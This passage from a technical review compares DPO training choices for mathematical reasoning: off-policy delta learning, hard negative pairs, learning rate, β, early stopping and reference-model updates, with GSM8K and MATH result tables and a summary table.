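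Off-policy pairs can work. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs of responses from two small models, always treating the larger model's response as the chosen one without checking which response was right. The table gives percent accuracy for the trained model and for the model that wrote the chosen responses.

| Chosen and rejected models | GSM8K: chosen model | GSM8K: after DPO | MATH: chosen model | MATH: after DPO |
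|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | | 76.0 | | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 41.6 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.1 | 42.6 |

Training on the preference pairs from weaker models worked about as well as training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which gave 84.2% on GSM8K and 42.6% on MATH. The Tülu 3 data used much stronger models and GPT-4o as a judge.

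Geng and colleagues conclude that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is better than its own. The Qwen 1.5B result on GSM8K supports this well, because the trained model improved although the chosen responses came from a model that scored almost 10 points lower. The MATH results are weaker evidence, because all three models that wrote chosen responses were better at MATH than the starting model, so ordinary imitation could explain the gains.

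They prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. A classifier's accuracy depends on how closely its direction matches the true one. Suppose two teachers, each a vector of length 1, have components of 0.3 and 0.1 in the true direction, and the student has 0.6. Imitating either teacher could make the student less accurate. But the better teacher minus the worse one has a component of +0.2, so moving the student along that difference helps, provided the teachers' other errors don't outweigh it. With enough dimensions, this holds for most pairs of teachers, but only if training stops before the student learns their errors. A language model is much more complicated, so the proof illustrates how delta learning could work but doesn't explain the GSM8K scores.

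DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected responses, so it can exaggerate that difference instead of matching the preferred responses. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, whereas DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1. If correct solutions in a dataset are also consistently longer than wrong ones, DPO may teach the model to write much longer solutions as well as correct ones, much as the Cantonese models learned to write long answers when asked for a single letter.

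Geng and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the preference matters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller 3B Llama model, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9% to 64.3%. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered the average to 63.2%. The changes in mathematics were in the expected directions but tiny. From a baseline of 83.7%, GSM8K accuracy rose to 84.2% with the original pairs, a gain of about seven problems, and fell to 83.4% with the reversed pairs.

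Xiong and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of training on text the model would not write itself. Including the Python interpreter's output in the loss lowered accuracy after DPO for all four starting models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.2 to 2.4 on MATH. They suggest that learning to predict the long error messages from bad code damages reasoning. *Sequent-Prover* also left Z3's output out of its loss.

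### Which wrong solutions make good rejected responses?

*Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) compared random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with pairs whose incorrect solution was nearly right. An automatic verifier scored each solution on six kinds of fault, including missing steps, contradictions between steps and wrong formulas. From about 600,000 solutions, it selected about 10,000 pairs in which the rejected solution was moderately wrong and had at least one clear structural or logical fault.

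In one example, a customer buys notebooks with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution calculates the discounted price as $10.80 but then subtracts the full price of $12 from $20. The table gives percent accuracy for three 1.5-billion-parameter models, averaged over five training runs for random pairs and three for hard pairs.

| Starting model | Test | Before | Random pairs | Hard pairs |
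|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| | MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| The same model after SFT on MetaMathQA | GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| | MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| | MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |

Random pairs raised GSM8K accuracy slightly and lowered MATH accuracy for all three models. One passage in the paper describes a slight MATH improvement for the first model, but the table and a later passage contradict it. The MATH drops of 0.8 to 1.1 points are each about one standard error if we count only the sampling error from the 5,000 test problems and treat the scores as independent. The repeated runs varied by only 0.5 to 0.7 points, so an unlucky training run is an unlikely cause.

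Hard pairs beat random ones by 2.4 to 3.0 points on MATH, or about three standard errors. This is good evidence that the whole procedure works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of rejected solutions. The verifier also favoured chosen solutions with coherent reasoning, which would remove lucky guesses. The hard pairs also had unequal weights in the loss, while the random pairs had equal weights. This weighting partly counteracts the selection, since the method selects wrong solutions that the model is confident about, then gives more weight to those with lower confidence. Training on the hard pairs with equal weights would show how much the selection contributes by itself.

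Lu, Zhu and Yu attribute the MATH losses to noise in labels that depend only on the final answer. They expect this noise to matter more there because the problems are harder and more varied. Squeezing could also explain the losses, since DPO should do less damage when it lowers the probability of wrong solutions that are likely under the model.

Geng and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the squeezing account. They built a dataset from each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Average accuracy on 11 benchmarks rose with the difference in rating between the chosen and rejected models until that difference reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The two datasets that made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse both had small rating differences. In these, the 72B model's responses were chosen over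 those of the 32B or 14B model. The rejected responses in *Olmo 3* were also far worse than the chosen ones, so the squeezing account would count them as easy negatives, yet accuracy rose.

The two findings are compatible if reliable labels matter more than the size of the difference. In a hard pair, the answer key establishes which solution is wrong. When nobody checks the answers and the models are close in ability, the weaker model often writes the better response. Even for pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models, about a fifth of GPT-4o's judgments contradicted the assumption that the larger model's response was better. Geng and colleagues explain the two failures differently. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during training, and because both responses came from models much stronger than the student, DPO may have made good behaviour less likely. Relabelling the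 72B and 32B pairs with an answer key would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Learning rate, β and when to stop

A developer who copies another group's DPO settings may get poor results even when DPO would work well with other settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026) tested a dense grid of settings on several sizes of one model family. The best learning rate varied with model size, and settings that worked well on one dataset did not carry over to another.

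Studies that search over learning rates tend to choose low ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes trying 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷ on pairs from two fixed models. The highest rate often made models much worse and the lowest was frequently the best, so the researchers extended the search to even lower values. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), which tests models on mathematics among other subjects, uses 5 × 10⁻⁸. But no single learning rate separates the successes from the failures. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, *Sequent-Prover* improved with $\beta=0.1$, while Xu, Mao and colleagues' models lost accuracy with $\beta=0.05$.

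The evidence on $\beta$ is also mixed. Xiong and colleagues changed it while keeping the rest of their three-round training the same.

| β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |

All three beat the starting scores of 77.5% and 46.1%, and all are within about 1.5 standard errors of the best. The smallest $\beta$ gave the largest gain in the first round but then fell behind. Xiong and colleagues think this happened because the model's solutions became too similar to make good training data for later rounds. If so, a developer who plans only one round might do best with a smaller $\beta$ than one who plans three.

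In *GroupDPO* (2026), smaller values of $\beta$ also did better. With an added NLL term, the average mathematics score of the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model after 1,139 steps was 46.3% at $\beta=2$, 44.4% at 5, 40.5% at 10 and 37.7% at 15. Without the NLL term, it was 42.8% at $\beta=2$. At $\beta=2$, a margin of only 0.5 would reduce the standard loss to 0.313, so these values probably belong to a length-normalized loss and aren't comparable with the usual 0.1. The trend still shows that a large $\beta$ can hold a model too close to its reference. On GSM8K, the variant in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which compares the two responses at every prefix, beat DPO most clearly at the smaller values tested, 0.5 and 1.0. This suggests that DPO can also do poorly when $\beta$ is too small, although it could instead reflect a strength of the variant.

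Stopping early seems to help. Xiong and colleagues tested their models every 50 steps on 1,000 held-out problems and usually found the best one between steps 150 and 600. With 32 pairs per step and 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round, a full pass takes about 470 to 625 steps, so the best model often came before the end. *Olmo 3* tunes the size of the dataset for the same reason. *Decomposing the Delta* describes training until the loss converges, then keeping the best checkpoint from just before that point. These results are unsurprising for correctness pairs, because the loss keeps rewarding a wider margin however wide it already is.

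### New pairs and a new reference model

In each new round of training, the developer samples solutions from the improved model and may also make that model the new reference model. Xiong and colleagues separated these two changes by running three rounds with new solutions but the original reference model. The final accuracy was 79.9% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH, compared with 83.9% and 51.2% when they also updated the reference. These differences are 2.7 and 3.2 standard errors.

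The run with the updated reference had already reached 81.5% and 49.1% after one round, when its reference was still the original model. The fixed-reference run ended below those scores, which suggests its later rounds were useless or harmful.

Updating the reference resets every margin to zero, so each new pair starts with a weight of 0.5. $\beta$ then limits how far the model moves in that round rather than in total. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this suits mathematics because checking a final answer gives a more accurate reward than judging a chat response, so there is less reason to keep the model near its starting point. However, they expect the model to forget more on other tasks.

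Evidence that refreshing the pairs alone helps is weaker. Pang and colleagues' second round did better than a larger first round, but it used a new reference model as well as new pairs. Sampling from a better model also leaves fewer wrong solutions to learn from. The share of correct solutions in Xiong and colleagues' samples rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last.

### Comparing single steps

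Comparing single steps should in theory help because it leaves out most of the text after an error. But Lai and colleagues' Step-DPO beat standard DPO by only 0.8 points for the 7B model, and the two methods used different preference pairs.

*DiffCoT* reports newer Step-DPO scores on AIME 2025, 10.0% for Qwen3-4B and 14.4% for Qwen3-8B, as baselines for another method. These scores don't measure how comparing steps affects accuracy. A controlled test would train two models on the same pairs of wrong and corrected solutions, where both solutions in a pair start with the same correct steps. One model would train on the full continuations, and the other on continuations cut off after the first step that differs. Since the shared steps cancel in the standard loss, any difference in accuracy would come from the later text.

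### The conditions compared

"Higher" and "lower" in this table refer to reasoning accuracy after DPO.

| Condition | Effect | Best evidence | Does it isolate the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More samples per problem | Higher, up to about 12 | Xiong and colleagues | Mostly; it also adds harder problems to the data |
| More SFT before DPO | Higher final score, similar gain from DPO | Xiong and colleagues | Yes, for one model |
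| SFT on the chosen responses first | Slightly lower in mathematics | Pang and colleagues | Yes, for one model from 2023 |
| Using rejected responses instead of more SFT | Higher, by amounts from almost nothing to many points | *Olmo 3*; *Sequent-Prover* | Largely, though the loss and training settings can differ too |
| On-policy pairs | Unclear | Yan and colleagues | Partly; results vary by model and test |
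| Leaving tool output out of the loss | Higher | Xiong and colleagues | Yes, for four models |
| Nearly correct rejected solutions | Higher | Lu, Zhu and Yu | No; the weights and chosen solutions also changed |
| Larger quality gap, without answer checks | Higher, then level | Geng and colleagues | Partly; label accuracy probably changes too |
| Lower learning rate | Often higher | *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Yes, but the best value depends on the model and data |
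| Smaller β | Higher or lower | Xiong and colleagues; *GroupDPO* | Yes, within each study |
| Stopping early | Usually higher | Xiong and colleagues | Partly; they chose the best checkpoint afterwards |
| Updating the reference each round | Higher | Xiong and colleagues | Yes, for one model |
| New pairs each round | Probably higher | Pang and colleagues | No; the reference changed too |
| Comparing single steps | Probably higher | Lai and colleagues | No; the pairs differed |
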